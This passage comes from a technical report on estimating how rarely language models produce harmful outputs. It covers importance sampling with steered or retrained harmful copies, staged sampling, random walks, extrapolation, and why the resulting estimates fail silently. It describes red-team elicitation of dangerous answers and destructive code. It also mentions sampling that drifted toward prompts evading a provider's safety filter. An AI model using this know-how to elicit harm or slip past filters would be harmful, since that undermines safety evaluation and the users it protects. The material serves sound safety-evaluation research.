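Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with those from 10,000 plain samples per request and matched them with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also report estimating probabilities near 10^−4 with 500 samples. If the gain is the same at that level, 500 samples are equivalent to 5,000 to 10,000 plain ones, which would contain at most one harmful output on average, so the estimate gives a rough order of magnitude. The plain-sampling estimates are also uncertain. A rate of 10^−3 in 10,000 samples is based on ten harmful outputs and has a 95% interval of about 4.8 × 10^−4 to 1.8 × 10^−3.

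The method also works for behaviour that users don't ask for. Angell and colleagues used leading but innocent questions, 20 for flattery and 20 for invented facts, and steered two models toward each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a separate test of the method on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per estimate and averaging five runs.

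| Category of request | Harm rate in 10,000 plain outputs | Estimate from the steered copy | Share of the copy's outputs that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

The estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. A single run of plain sampling with 1,024 outputs would have had standard errors of about 19%, 16% and 62%. The last column suggests why the method did badly. In two of the three categories, the altered copy gave harmful answers less often than the original model, so sampling from it made the weights uneven without producing more harmful outputs. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and importance sampling can't improve much on plain sampling when harm is this common. But the results show that a steered copy isn't automatically a good proposal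 distribution.

They also tested a rarer event, a toxic story from a small model that writes children's stories. The probability of such a story was 1.24 × 10^−5, and each run used 14,336 samples. The steered method's estimates averaged 1.67 × 10^−5, with a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10^−5 between runs, compared with 2.9 × 10^−5 for plain sampling, as calculated from the probability and sample size. Re and colleagues warn about this case, in which importance sampling has the higher variance. Even so, the steered method gave an estimate of zero in only about 11% of runs, whereas plain sampling would do so in about 84%.

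A proposal also works well only for the definition of harm it was built for. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the judge's threshold until the event was nearly seven times as common, then reused the old samples. The steered method's error rose from 3% to 58% because the copy had learned to produce the most toxic stories and generated too few of the milder ones that now counted.

### A retrained copy

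The steered method needs examples of the behaviour to find a steering direction, and harmful outputs to choose the settings. If harm has a probability of 10^−9, collecting those outputs is as hard as estimating the probability in the first place. Yang and colleagues designed Iterative Unalignment to avoid this problem. It retrains a copy of the policy to produce the harmful behaviour, then uses the copy as the proposal distribution.

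1. Start with an exact copy of the policy and add a small set of trainable adjustments to its weights.
2. Draw 128 outputs from the copy.
3. Score them with a surrogate, a signal that rises as the event becomes more likely and that is useful even when no output contains the event.
4. Subtract a penalty for departing from the original policy.
5. Change the adjustments in the direction that improves the total, and repeat from step 2, for 300 rounds in all.
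6. Freeze the copy, draw fresh outputs and weight them by the ratio of their probabilities under the original and the copy.

The surrogate can be inaccurate without biasing the estimate, since a separate yes-or-no test decides which outputs count, but its errors affect the variance. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate that rewards any delete command would also favour attempts that fail for lack of permissions, which wastes some samples but covers all the ways the event can happen. A surrogate that rewards only one kind of delete command would be worse, because the copy might almost never produce the other kinds, which would have huge weights when they did appear.

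The penalty is the KL divergence of the copy from the original, computed over the whole vocabulary at each token and summed over the output. It is meant to make the copy produce the event through outputs that the original policy would also produce. If the penalty is too weak, the copy settles on a few easy outputs and the estimate is far too low, but if it is too strong, the event stays too rare to sample.

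No single penalty strength suits every event, so the method adjusts the penalty during training. After each round, it measures how evenly the importance weights are spread. It raises the penalty if a few outputs hold most of the weight and lowers it if the weights are more even than the target. The method uses the weights of all outputs until a tenth of the outputs contain the event. After that, it uses only the weights of outputs with the event and sets a higher target for evenness. Evenly spread weights in a batch can still be misleading, because they don't reflect ways the event could occur that the copy never sampled.

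### Tests down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 combinations of event, model and output length, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing anywhere in a continuation of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. The rarest of these events had a probability of about 10^−9. Other events required three given tokens, in order or in any order, or a high score from a simple profanity classifier.

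The table gives the number of samples needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of runs to produce an estimate within a factor of ten of the true probability. The first three rows are averages over ten events with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7, and the last two are for single events. The last column gives the gain in computing time, including the time spent training the copy.

| Event | Samples from the copy | Plain samples | Gain |
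|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 10-token output | 349 | 87 million | 1,750 |
| One token, 30-token output | 255 | 77 million | 1,660 |
| One token, 50-token output | 1,103 | 92 million | 949 |
| Three tokens in order (probability 1.3 × 10^−6) | 1,152 | 2.4 million | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order (probability 3.7 × 10^−6) | 4,096 | 805,000 | 11 |

For the single-token events in the table, the gain stayed above 800 at every level of accuracy that Yang and colleagues plotted. At 50 tokens, an estimate took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with more than 24 days for plain sampling. For outputs of the same length, Gemma-2 needed 1,445 samples, compared with 349 for GPT-2, but plain sampling would have needed 135 million.

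Training makes the method inefficient for common events. For three common words in any order, with a probability of 0.0066, it took nearly 150 times as much compute as plain sampling. The drop in the last two rows of the table is also partly because those events are more common. But the three-token event in any order needed 4,096 samples even though it was far more likely than the single-token events. Its complexity clearly matters, since the copy has to cover every order in which the tokens can appear.

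These events stand in for harm. Yang and colleagues chose them because their true probabilities can be measured, so the estimates can be checked against them. Counting occurrences of an event with probability 10^−9 would take about 10^11 outputs to get within 10%. But when the event is the appearance of a single token, the model's own probabilities give the chance at each step that the token comes next, even if it doesn't. Adding up these chances until the token first appears gives a useful number from every ordinary output. About a million outputs were enough to determine the probability of the rarest event on each model to within roughly 1%. There is no equivalent method when a judge has to read a whole answer.

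Harm is probably harder to estimate than these events. A copy can produce a rare token by changing one choice in 50 and leaving the rest almost unchanged, which keeps the weights stable. Harmful help may require many unusual choices in a row, as the three-token events did on a small scale. The surrogate for a single token was also nearly perfect because it raised the probability of the exact token being estimated, whereas a developer worried about sabotage doesn't know which words it will contain. When Yang and colleagues trained a copy to write "connect" and used it to estimate events that allowed other words or required additional ones, the error grew with the mismatch.

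The results are still the best evidence that importance sampling can measure probabilities as small as those a quantilizer's designer cares about. The designer in the earlier example needed p to be at most 10^−8, and Yang and colleagues measured events ten times rarer, though only for one fixed input at a time and for outputs of at most 50 tokens.

### What access each method needs

| Method | What the evaluator needs |
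|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Outputs from the policy |
| Attack prompt | The probability of every token of a given text, under both prompts |
| Steered copy | The model's weights, examples of the behaviour, and some harmful outputs for choosing the settings |
| Retrained copy | The model's weights, enough computing power to train on them, and a surrogate |

Of the three importance sampling methods, attack prompts require the least access to the model, but they still require more than a text-only service provides. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as another way to build an unsafe copy, and suggest looking for proposal distributions that require only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of an answer. Eshra and colleagues' method requires only outputs, with as few as 200 evaluations, but it applies to a distribution of prompts rather than one fixed prompt.

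None of the three importance sampling methods works when the reference policy is a human one. To sample under an attack, an evaluator could pressure people, for example by offering them money to break a rule, and observe how many give in. But nobody can compute how likely the same person was to take exactly the same action without the offer, so the evaluator can't weight the results. The other two methods require steering activations or retraining a copy, which is impossible with people. An evaluator can apply the methods to a model trained to imitate the people, but this estimates the model's probability of harm, not theirs. That is the probability the designer needs if the quantilizer draws its actions from the model. If the quantilizer chooses among actions proposed by actual people, the designer can use only plain sampling and records of what people have done.

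## How reweighted estimates go wrong and how to check them

An unbiased estimate can still be far too low in almost every run, and the data from such a run may look perfectly sound.

### Scarce harm and uneven weights

An estimate can be noisy because harmful samples are scarce or because their weights are uneven. Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two. Write r for the share of the proposal's samples that are harmful. To measure unevenness, divide each harmful sample's weight by the average weight of harmful samples, subtract 1 and square the result. Write v for the average of these squares over all the harmful samples that the proposal could produce. Then for n samples

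(standard error / p)² = (1/n) · [ (1 − r)/r + v/r ].

The term (1 − r)/r is zero if every sample is harmful, and v/r is zero if all harmful samples have the same weight. Plain sampling gives every sample the same weight, but its r equals p, so (1 − r)/r is very large when harm is rare.

In the earlier worked example, the stronger attack generator had r = 0.1 and v = 0, so the formula gives a standard error of √(9/1,000), or 9.5% of p, for 1,000 attacks. Suppose the red team replaces it with a more aggressive one that has r = 0.9 and v = 50. Its attacks succeed nine times as often, which cuts the scarcity term from 9 to 0.1, but the unevenness term rises from 0 to 56, and the standard error grows to 24% of p.

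An evaluator can estimate r fairly reliably from a run, but not v. The samples that contribute most to v have the largest weights, and the proposal produces those least often. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes more generally that the variance is usually harder to estimate than the original quantity.

### How many samples an estimate needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a result about the number of samples. Take the harmful cases in the proportions in which the reference policy produces them, and compute the KL divergence of this distribution from the proposal. The required number of samples is roughly

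n ≈ e^KL(harmful cases‖proposal).

A run many times larger than the sample size the formula gives will probably estimate p closely, and one many times smaller will probably underestimate it. This threshold is precise only if the logarithm of the weight varies little among harmful cases. For plain sampling, the divergence is ln(1/p), so the formula gives 1/p, the number of samples expected to contain one harmful output.

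Angell and colleagues chose the settings of their steered copy to minimise this divergence. But they had to estimate it from harmful outputs they had already sampled, so any kind of harm missing from those samples had no influence on the choice.

The variance can greatly overstate the number of samples needed. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples uses 100 tosses of a fair coin as the proposal for 100 tosses of a biased one. If the biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, their formula gives about 3,700 samples, while a calculation from the variance gives 2.8 million, because most of the variance comes from outcomes that have almost no effect on the answer. The 3,700 is also rough, since the weights in this example vary enough to raise or lower it by a factor of about 50.

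Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the rough figure with an exact condition, which holds in the limit as events become rarer. The estimate converges on p if and only if n is much larger than the weight divided by p for almost all harmful cases drawn from the reference policy.

### A missed route to harm

Suppose a reference policy causes harm in two ways. It gives dangerous answers, which contribute 2 × 10^−6 to p, and it writes code that destroys users' files, which contributes 5 × 10^−5. The red team's generator mostly produces dangerous questions. Half of its samples contain a dangerous answer, but only one in a million contains destructive code.

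A run of 1,000 samples has a (1 − 10^−6)^1,000 = 99.9% chance of containing no destructive code. About 500 of the samples are dangerous answers, each with a weight of 2 × 10^−6/0.5 = 4 × 10^−6, so the estimate is 2 × 10^−6. The true p is 5.2 × 10^−5, 26 times higher.

The estimator is still unbiased. In about one run in a thousand, a piece of destructive code appears with a weight of 5 × 10^−5/10^−6, or 50, and the estimate jumps to 0.05, nearly 1,000 times too high. Averaged over all runs, these jumps add the 5 × 10^−5 that the other runs miss.

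Destructive code makes up 96% of the harm this policy causes, so a typical harmful case has a weight of 50. Beh and colleagues' condition therefore requires far more than 50/(5.2 × 10^−5), or about 960,000, samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives 510,000. For plain sampling, both give about 19,000. The generator is therefore much worse than plain sampling for this policy, even though half of its samples are harmful.

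Beh and colleagues prove that importance sampling can fail at sample sizes where plain sampling works whenever the proposal produces an event much less often than the original distribution does. With 140,000 samples, for example, plain sampling would produce about seven cases of destructive code, while sampling from the proposal would produce 0.14 on average.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, while developing tests for self-driving cars. In their example, a number follows a standard bell curve, and a failure occurs if it is very high or very low. The proposal is a bell curve centred on the threshold for high values. If failure means a value above 5 or below −4.5, the true probability is 3.7 × 10^−6, and most of it comes from values below −4.5. The proposal samples those with a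 probability of about 10^−21, so in practice the estimate settles at 2.9 × 10^−7, about 13 times too low. Arief and colleagues show that the measured error stays small, so the user has no sign that the estimate is wrong.

### Why the usual diagnostics don't reveal it

The most common diagnostic is the effective sample size,

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of samples if all weights are the same, and it is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. The 500 dangerous answers in the example have an effective sample size of 500, the maximum. If the evaluator could include every harmful case the generator might produce, in the right proportions, the effective sample size would be about two millionths of the maximum. A run that misses destructive code also misses the weights that would lower the effective sample size.

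Including the harmless samples doesn't help. They have weights of about 2 in this example, so the effective sample size of all 1,000 samples is again about 500. That figure almost entirely reflects the harmless samples, because the dangerous answers have negligible weights. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula doesn't account for what the evaluator is trying to estimate, even though the same samples can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. The formula also depends only on the weights, so 500 copies of one output would give the same effective sample size as 500 different outputs with the same weights.

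The standard error calculated from the run has the same weakness. In the example it is about 3% of the estimate, whereas the true standard error is about 30 times p. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that using the estimated variance to decide when to stop sampling is wrong in principle, because for any tolerance there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below it, whatever the problem and however inaccurate the estimate. The sample size in their proof is extremely large, but the problem also occurs at a realistic scale. In their coin example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small over a run of a million samples, which made the estimate look more accurate than it was.

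They suggest looking instead at the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs, and accepting the estimate if this share is below a threshold such as 1%. This test worked in the coin example, but they also describe a case where it fails. Among a million equally likely samples, all but one have a weight of 0.5, and the other has a weight of about 500,000. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss the heavy one. The largest share is then 0.1%, so the estimate passes the test even though it is half the true value. In the destructive-code example, the largest share among the harmful samples is 0.2%, which also passes.

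Another common check is whether the weights of all samples, harmful and harmless, average about 1, as they should. If the average is 0.7, the proposal is probably missing a large part of what the policy does. But in a run of 1,000 samples, this check can't detect that the proposal is missing all the destructive code, because that lowers the average by only 5 × 10^−5, and random variation in the average is about 600 times as large.

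Repeating the run doesn't reveal the problem either. Twenty independent runs with the same generator would have a 98% chance of all missing the destructive code, and their estimates would agree closely.

### A limit for every proposal

A better generator would solve the problem in this example, but no proposal is reliable for every possible policy. The proof treats each input-output pair as one case.

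1. Divide the ordinary cases into n parts that each have a probability of 1/n.
2. The proposal's probabilities for these parts add up to at most 1, so at least one part has a probability of 1/n or less under the proposal.
3. The chance that n independent draws all miss this part is at least (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37%.
4. Compare a policy that never causes harm with one that causes harm in exactly this part. For the harmless policy p is 0, and for the other it is 1/n. Whenever the draws miss the part, the evaluator sees the same results for both.

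If the evaluator responds to a clean run by claiming that p is below 1/n, the claim will be wrong at least 37% of the time for the harmful policy. To get the matching result for 95% confidence, use n/3 parts instead. Some part then has a probability of at most 3/n under the proposal, and n draws miss it about 5% of the time or more. **Without assumptions about where harm lies, no proposal can therefore give a 95% upper limit below about 3/n, which plain sampling already provides.**

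Even if the sample includes harm from elsewhere, the missed part could still add 3/n to p. Choosing each draw based on the earlier ones could lower the limit by a factor of about three at most, because n draws can still cover only n parts. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives a related result that, for some quantities, importance sampling is likely to have a large error if the sample is too small for the divergence between the two distributions.

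Lower limits are much easier to get. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would be above the true value. Dividing any importance sampling estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower limit on p, however poor the proposal. If the judge is reliable, an evaluator can use this limit to show that a policy is too dangerous for a quantilizer. To show that a policy is safe enough while using fewer samples than plain sampling needs, the evaluator has to assume something about where the harm is.

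Arief and colleagues obtain an upper limit on the failure rate by assuming that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. For instance, if a car crashes when the vehicle ahead brakes at a certain strength, it must also crash when that vehicle brakes harder. They train a classifier on initial samples and adjust it until the region it labels as dangerous is certain, under this assumption, to contain every failure. The probability of that region is the upper limit. A poor classifier makes the limit too high but never too low. Nobody has a comparable ordering for text, in which any request more extreme than one that leads to harm must also lead to harm.

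The importance sampling results for language models also depend on assumptions. For instance, an evaluator who uses Yang and colleagues' method to test for sabotage assumes that the training signal leads to every important kind of sabotage.

### Mixing in plain samples

A partial safeguard, which Kim and colleagues used for inputs, is to draw a fraction a of the samples from the ordinary distribution and the reference policy, and the rest from the attack proposal. Chatterjee and Diaconis credit Hesterberg with the idea of using mixtures and Owen and Zhou with a practical version of it. If g is the attack proposal's probability for a case and d is its ordinary probability, the weight becomes

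w = d / (a·d + (1 − a)·g) ≤ 1/a.

The token-by-token mixing in Angell and colleagues' method gives a looser cap, because the limits on the tokens' ratios multiply.

The mixture also provides an upper limit that needs no assumptions. It produces harm with a probability of at least a · p, so after n samples without harm, the rule for clean samples gives

p ≤ 3/(an).

However, the limit is 1/a times as high as with plain sampling alone. At a = 0.2, a designer needs 1.5 billion clean samples instead of 300 million to show that p is at most 10^−8.

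If the red team in the example mixes in 20% plain samples, its chance of finding destructive code in 1,000 draws rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. The estimate will still usually be 2 × 10^−6. But because the weights are capped, the evaluator can also calculate an upper limit of about 0.015, or 7,500 times the estimate. Publishing both figures would show how much the lower one depends on the choice of generator.

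### When the judge is wrong

Everything so far assumes the judge labels outputs correctly. Suppose p is 10^−6 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. Plain sampling then converges on 10^−6 + 10^−4, which is 101 times p, so drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. In this example, 99% of the flagged outputs are harmless.

Importance sampling can hide this error. If half of the proposal's samples are harmful, each harmless one has a weight of about 2. A run of 1,000 includes about 500 harmless samples, and in 95% of runs the judge flags none of them, so the estimate is close to 10^−6. In the other 5%, a false alarm with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.002, which is 2,000 times p. False alarms cause the same kind of problem as the destructive code, because the proposal rarely produces them but each has a far larger weight than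 the other flagged samples.

Missed harm usually matters less. A judge that overlooks half of the harmful outputs at random halves the estimate, which is a small error on this scale. The error is much larger if the judge overlooks a whole category. A judge trained on chat answers might not recognise destructive code, and the estimate would then leave out 96% of p in the earlier example.

Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation of their method and add that a capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways the judge doesn't detect. Their comparison with plain sampling can't reveal such errors because they used the same judge for both sets of outputs.

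People can remove most false alarms by rereading only the flagged outputs. If p is 10^−6, ten million plain samples contain about 10 harmful outputs and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so reviewers have roughly 1,010 outputs to read. But they have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they add 10 harmless outputs to the 10 harmful ones and double the estimate. At p = 10^−8, there would be 10,000 false alarms for every harmful output, and the same error rate would make the estimate about 100 times too high.

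### Checks and what they can detect

An evaluator can look for missed routes by comparing estimates from different kinds of proposal. Suppose a colleague builds a generator from ordinary programming tasks. Destructive code appears in 10% of its samples and dangerous answers in 0.01%. A run of 1,000 samples from this generator usually gives an estimate of about 5 × 10^−5, which is 25 times the red team's estimate of 2 × 10^−6. Dividing the new estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower limit of 2.5 × 10^−6, so the red team's estimate is probably too low. When two proposals disagree, the higher estimate is therefore more trustworthy, provided the judge's labels and the weights are correct.

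The evaluator can also draw half of the samples from each generator and calculate every weight from the two generators' combined probability. The table compares the options for runs of 1,000 samples.

| Source of the samples | Chance of finding destructive code | True standard error, as a share of p |
|---|---|---|
| Red team's generator | 0.1% | 3,040% |
| Red team's generator with 20% plain samples | 1.1% | 925% |
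| Plain sampling | 4.9% | 439% |
| Both generators, half each | almost 100% | 13% |

Agreement between estimates from several proposals is good evidence only if the proposals differ. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, warn that several proposals may all sample the same region even when the weights look well balanced. They suggest measuring the effective number of proposals, which is lower than the actual number when proposals are similar. Two steered copies built from the same refusal direction will probably miss the same harms, so their agreement is weak evidence. A steered copy and a generator built from users' tasks have less in common, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

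Comparing reweighted estimates with plain sampling on more common harms can reveal mistakes in calculating the weights, as well as proposals that work badly in general. It doesn't show that the proposal covers rarer harms, which may arise in other ways. Plain samples can also test the estimate directly. If p really were 2 × 10^−6, a run of 100,000 plain samples would contain 0.2 harmful outputs on average. The policy in the example would produce about five, which would show that the estimate was far too low. A run of this size can detect only harm with a probability above roughly 3 × 10^−5.

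Mean squared relative error is a poor score for these comparisons because it hardly penalises underestimates. An estimate of zero has an error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the event with the worst estimates had a probability of about 10^−10, and the estimates were mostly too low. Yet that event showed the largest improvement over plain sampling when scored by mean squared error. Yang and colleagues prefer to report how many factors of ten separate the estimate from the true value in 95% of runs. Parulekar and Liu argue that the score should reflect the consequences of each kind of error. They suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be better for auditing catastrophic risk, since its bias provides a margin of safety.

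Evaluators can test coverage with planted failures. Someone outside the evaluation team trains a copy of the policy to cause an additional kind of harm and measures the rate of that harm by plain sampling. If the rate is 5 × 10^−5, a million samples would contain about 50 cases, enough to measure it to within about 14%. The evaluators then build their proposals from scratch without knowing what the harm is. If their estimate doesn't rise by about 5 × 10^−5, their method misses harm of that kind. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because natural failures may be harder to find than planted ones.

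People should also read the flagged samples with the largest weights. This can expose false alarms, errors in the calculated probabilities, and estimates that depend on one or two outputs. It can't reveal a kind of harm that is absent from the run, and 99.9% of the red team's runs contain no destructive code. If destructive code appears, its weight is more than 12 million times that of a dangerous answer, so an evaluator might be tempted to discard it as an outlier. That would remove the only evidence of the policy's main fault. The evaluator should instead build a new proposal that produces similar cases, then make the final estimate from fresh samples.

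## Estimating harm when direct search finds too little

All the estimates so far require harmful outputs in the sample. If neither plain sampling nor a good proposal distribution produces any, an evaluator can estimate the probability of harm in stages, extrapolate from conditions where harm is more common, or model the network's internal activity. Each method relies on an assumption that becomes harder to check as harm becomes rarer.

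### Approaching harm in stages

Staged sampling, which engineers call splitting or subset simulation, replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. The evaluator needs a score for how close an output comes to harm, and a series of rising thresholds that ends at harm itself. Every harmful output passes all the thresholds, so

p = P(pass the first) × P(pass the second, given the first) × … × P(harm, given all the others).

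A typical procedure has three steps.

1. Draw 1,000 samples and set the first threshold so that the top 100 pass it.
2. Starting from those 100, make 900 small random changes and undo any that takes a sample back below the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps the samples in the proportions in which they ordinarily occur.
3. Set the next threshold so that the top 100 of the new set pass it, and repeat until the threshold reaches the level that counts as harm.

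If a tenth of the samples pass at each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1^6 = 10^−6. The evaluator has run the policy 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 times. If the samples were independent, the standard error would be √(6 × 9/1,000), or about 23% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need about 18.5 million outputs to be as precise. The real error is larger because all the samples in each later stage descend from the same 100 samples.

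The method needs fewer outputs only if the score rises as outputs get closer to harm. If the only score is a judge's yes-or-no verdict, the first 1,000 outputs all score zero and there is no top tenth to keep. A score can also rise gradually towards one kind of harm but not another. Vaguer, milder answers might lead to dangerous ones, while a program that destroys files looks ordinary until its last line. The stages would then find dangerous answers but almost never destructive code, and the estimate would leave out most of p, as the red team's estimate did in the earlier example.

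Eshra and colleagues used a staged sampling system called RARETRAP to estimate how often models write replies of at least 20,000 tokens. It scores replies by length, so it also works on models without open weights. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the intermediate thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and each contributed a factor of 0.1 to the estimate. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10^−4. This took 3,700 calls. Plain sampling would have produced about one such reply in that many. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimated rate was 1.3 × 10^−2, from 1,900 calls.

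Some of Sonnet's climb came from the early stages selecting for prompts that get past the provider's safety filter, an effect that had little to do with long replies. The filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% by the last stage.

In each of four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. Length is also an unusually good score, since a reply must pass 1,000 tokens before it can reach 20,000, and few harms have a comparable score.

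### A random walk through outputs

A related method raises the pressure toward rare outputs gradually instead of setting thresholds. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample from a series of distorted distributions in which the probability of an output y is proportional to

π(y) · exp(λ · score(y)).

At λ = 0 this distribution is the reference policy, and a larger λ gives more weight to higher scores. To sample from it, they cut an output at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and are more likely to accept the result if its score went up. The weights for combining samples from different values of λ depend only on the scores, because the policy's probabilities cancel. The method therefore needs a model that can continue a given text, but doesn't need token probabilities.

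Dorman and colleagues tested the walk on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often the model writes text that is very hard to read. The walk used about as many tokens as 4.2 million plain samples. It estimated probabilities orders of magnitude below the smallest that plain sampling could estimate, and covered reading levels at which plain sampling had found no examples.

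Two results show why estimates of harm made this way need checking. Doubling the length of the walk changed some estimates for the rarest outputs by nearly their full size, so Dorman and colleagues trust those only to the right order of magnitude. Many of the stories scored as hardest to read were also nonsense. The readability formula counts letters per word, and the walk found stories in which a rhinoceros's name repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave such text a fairly high probability even though nothing like it appears in its training data. If a harm score has a similar loophole, a walk will find it, so someone has to read the outputs before the estimate can be trusted.

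Reading difficulty varies smoothly from story to story, but most serious harms are absent from almost every output. Dorman and colleagues say that for properties this rare, an evaluator must first build a smoothly varying substitute that correlates well with the property.

### Choosing which half-written outputs to continue

An evaluator can also apply stages while the policy is still generating its outputs. The Weighted Ensemble method of Liu and colleagues starts many outputs at once, pauses them at intervals, and shifts effort toward the ones that look likely to end in harm.

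Suppose there are 1,000 partial outputs, each with a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them look suspicious. The method puts these 10 in one group, with a total weight of 0.01, and the other 990 in another, with a total weight of 0.99. It then copies the suspicious outputs until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.01/500, or 2 × 10^−5. It drops about half of the ordinary-looking outputs to leave 500, each with a weight of 0.99/500, or about 0.002. Each copy of a suspicious output continues separately, and if five of them end in harm, they add 10^−4 to the estimate.

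The estimate is unbiased whatever rule forms the groups, because the policy itself generates every token and regrouping never changes a group's total weight. But a bad rule makes the estimate noisier. If most harm begins in ordinary-looking text, the method halves the number of chances to see it and doubles the weight of each case.

Liu and colleagues measured this effect on the rare toxic stories they had used to test the steered copy. An efficiency of 2 in the table means the method needs half as many samples as plain sampling.

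| How the method groups partial stories | Runs with an estimate of zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity score | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| By activity in layer 3 at the latest token, then by score | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| By activity in layer 3 and the final layer, then by score | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| By average activity in layer 4, then by score | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The toxicity score alone made the method worse than plain sampling. It measures what a story already contains, and stories that turn toxic usually have nothing toxic in their first few words. The model's internal activity carries some information about where the text is heading, so grouping by that activity early on and switching to the score later worked better. The gain was still a factor of about 2, far smaller than the factor of thousands in the six-stage example, and an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which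 layer's activity to use.

The steered copy had estimated the rate badly for three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. For these, the combined grouping gave average errors of 14%, 16% and 26%. Individual runs varied by about 20%, 20% and 27% of the true rate. Plain sampling with the same number of outputs would vary more than this only for illegal goods, the rarest category.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in their other story test and reused the old samples to make new estimates. The errors were 1% to 2% for three versions of Weighted Ensemble that used internal activity, compared with 58% for the steered copy.

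The ideal grouping would use the probability that a partial output ends in harm. *Twisted* sequential Monte Carlo tries to learn an approximation of this probability. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) explains that, at every length, partial texts should appear as often as they occur as openings of the final texts of interest. The learned version did badly in Liu and colleagues' tests. On the toxic stories, its estimates varied more between runs than estimates from plain sampling would have, and for the Llama requests about illegal goods, all five runs returned zero. Liu and colleagues list an adaptive multilevel version from August 2026, by four of the same researchers, among the methods that build a proposal, but they didn't include it in these comparisons.

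### Extending a line through the riskiest inputs

Staged methods still have to reach the harm. Extrapolation measures something more common and assumes that the trend continues.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across inputs. They measure the elicitation probability e(x) for each input in a small test and use the largest values to forecast the largest value in a much bigger set. Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one input in n exceeds. They convert each e(x) to a score,

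ψ = −ln(−ln e(x)),

which rises with e(x). The theory of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, and in that case the score that one input in n exceeds rises in a straight line with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

A straight line in ψ means that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−12 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−9. The exponent has shrunk in size from 12 to 9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each tenfold increase gives a forecast of 10^−6.75 for the worst of 10,000 inputs, 10^−5.1 for the worst of 100,000 and 10^−3.8, or about 1 in 6,000, for the worst of a million. The developer can therefore forecast that some inputs will cause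 harmful outputs fairly often, even though the test might never produce one.

In the main tests, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely Claude models were to give a specific dangerous sentence about a chemical or biological substance. They used results from 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they went from 900 inputs to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

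The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, since the good forecasts can contribute at most 0.72 of the 1.7. The line is fitted to only ten points, so an unusual sample of test inputs can tilt it.

To get closer to p, Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one match when the policy answers each of n inputs once. Averaged over sets of inputs from D, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so forecasting it amounts to forecasting p. With tests of 1,000 inputs, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or 20-fold. A specific sentence is also much rarer than harm in general. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. The method predicted whether any input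 would produce such answers more than half the time, and 75% of its predictions were correct.

Each of these forecasts applies only to the distribution its test inputs came from. The queries about dangerous substances came from an attacker model, so those forecasts describe an attack distribution R. They estimate how much more effective the red team's best attack will be if the team writes 100 times as many attacks. To estimate p, the test inputs have to come from D, and most ordinary inputs have elicitation probabilities too small to measure by counting. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring these with importance sampling.

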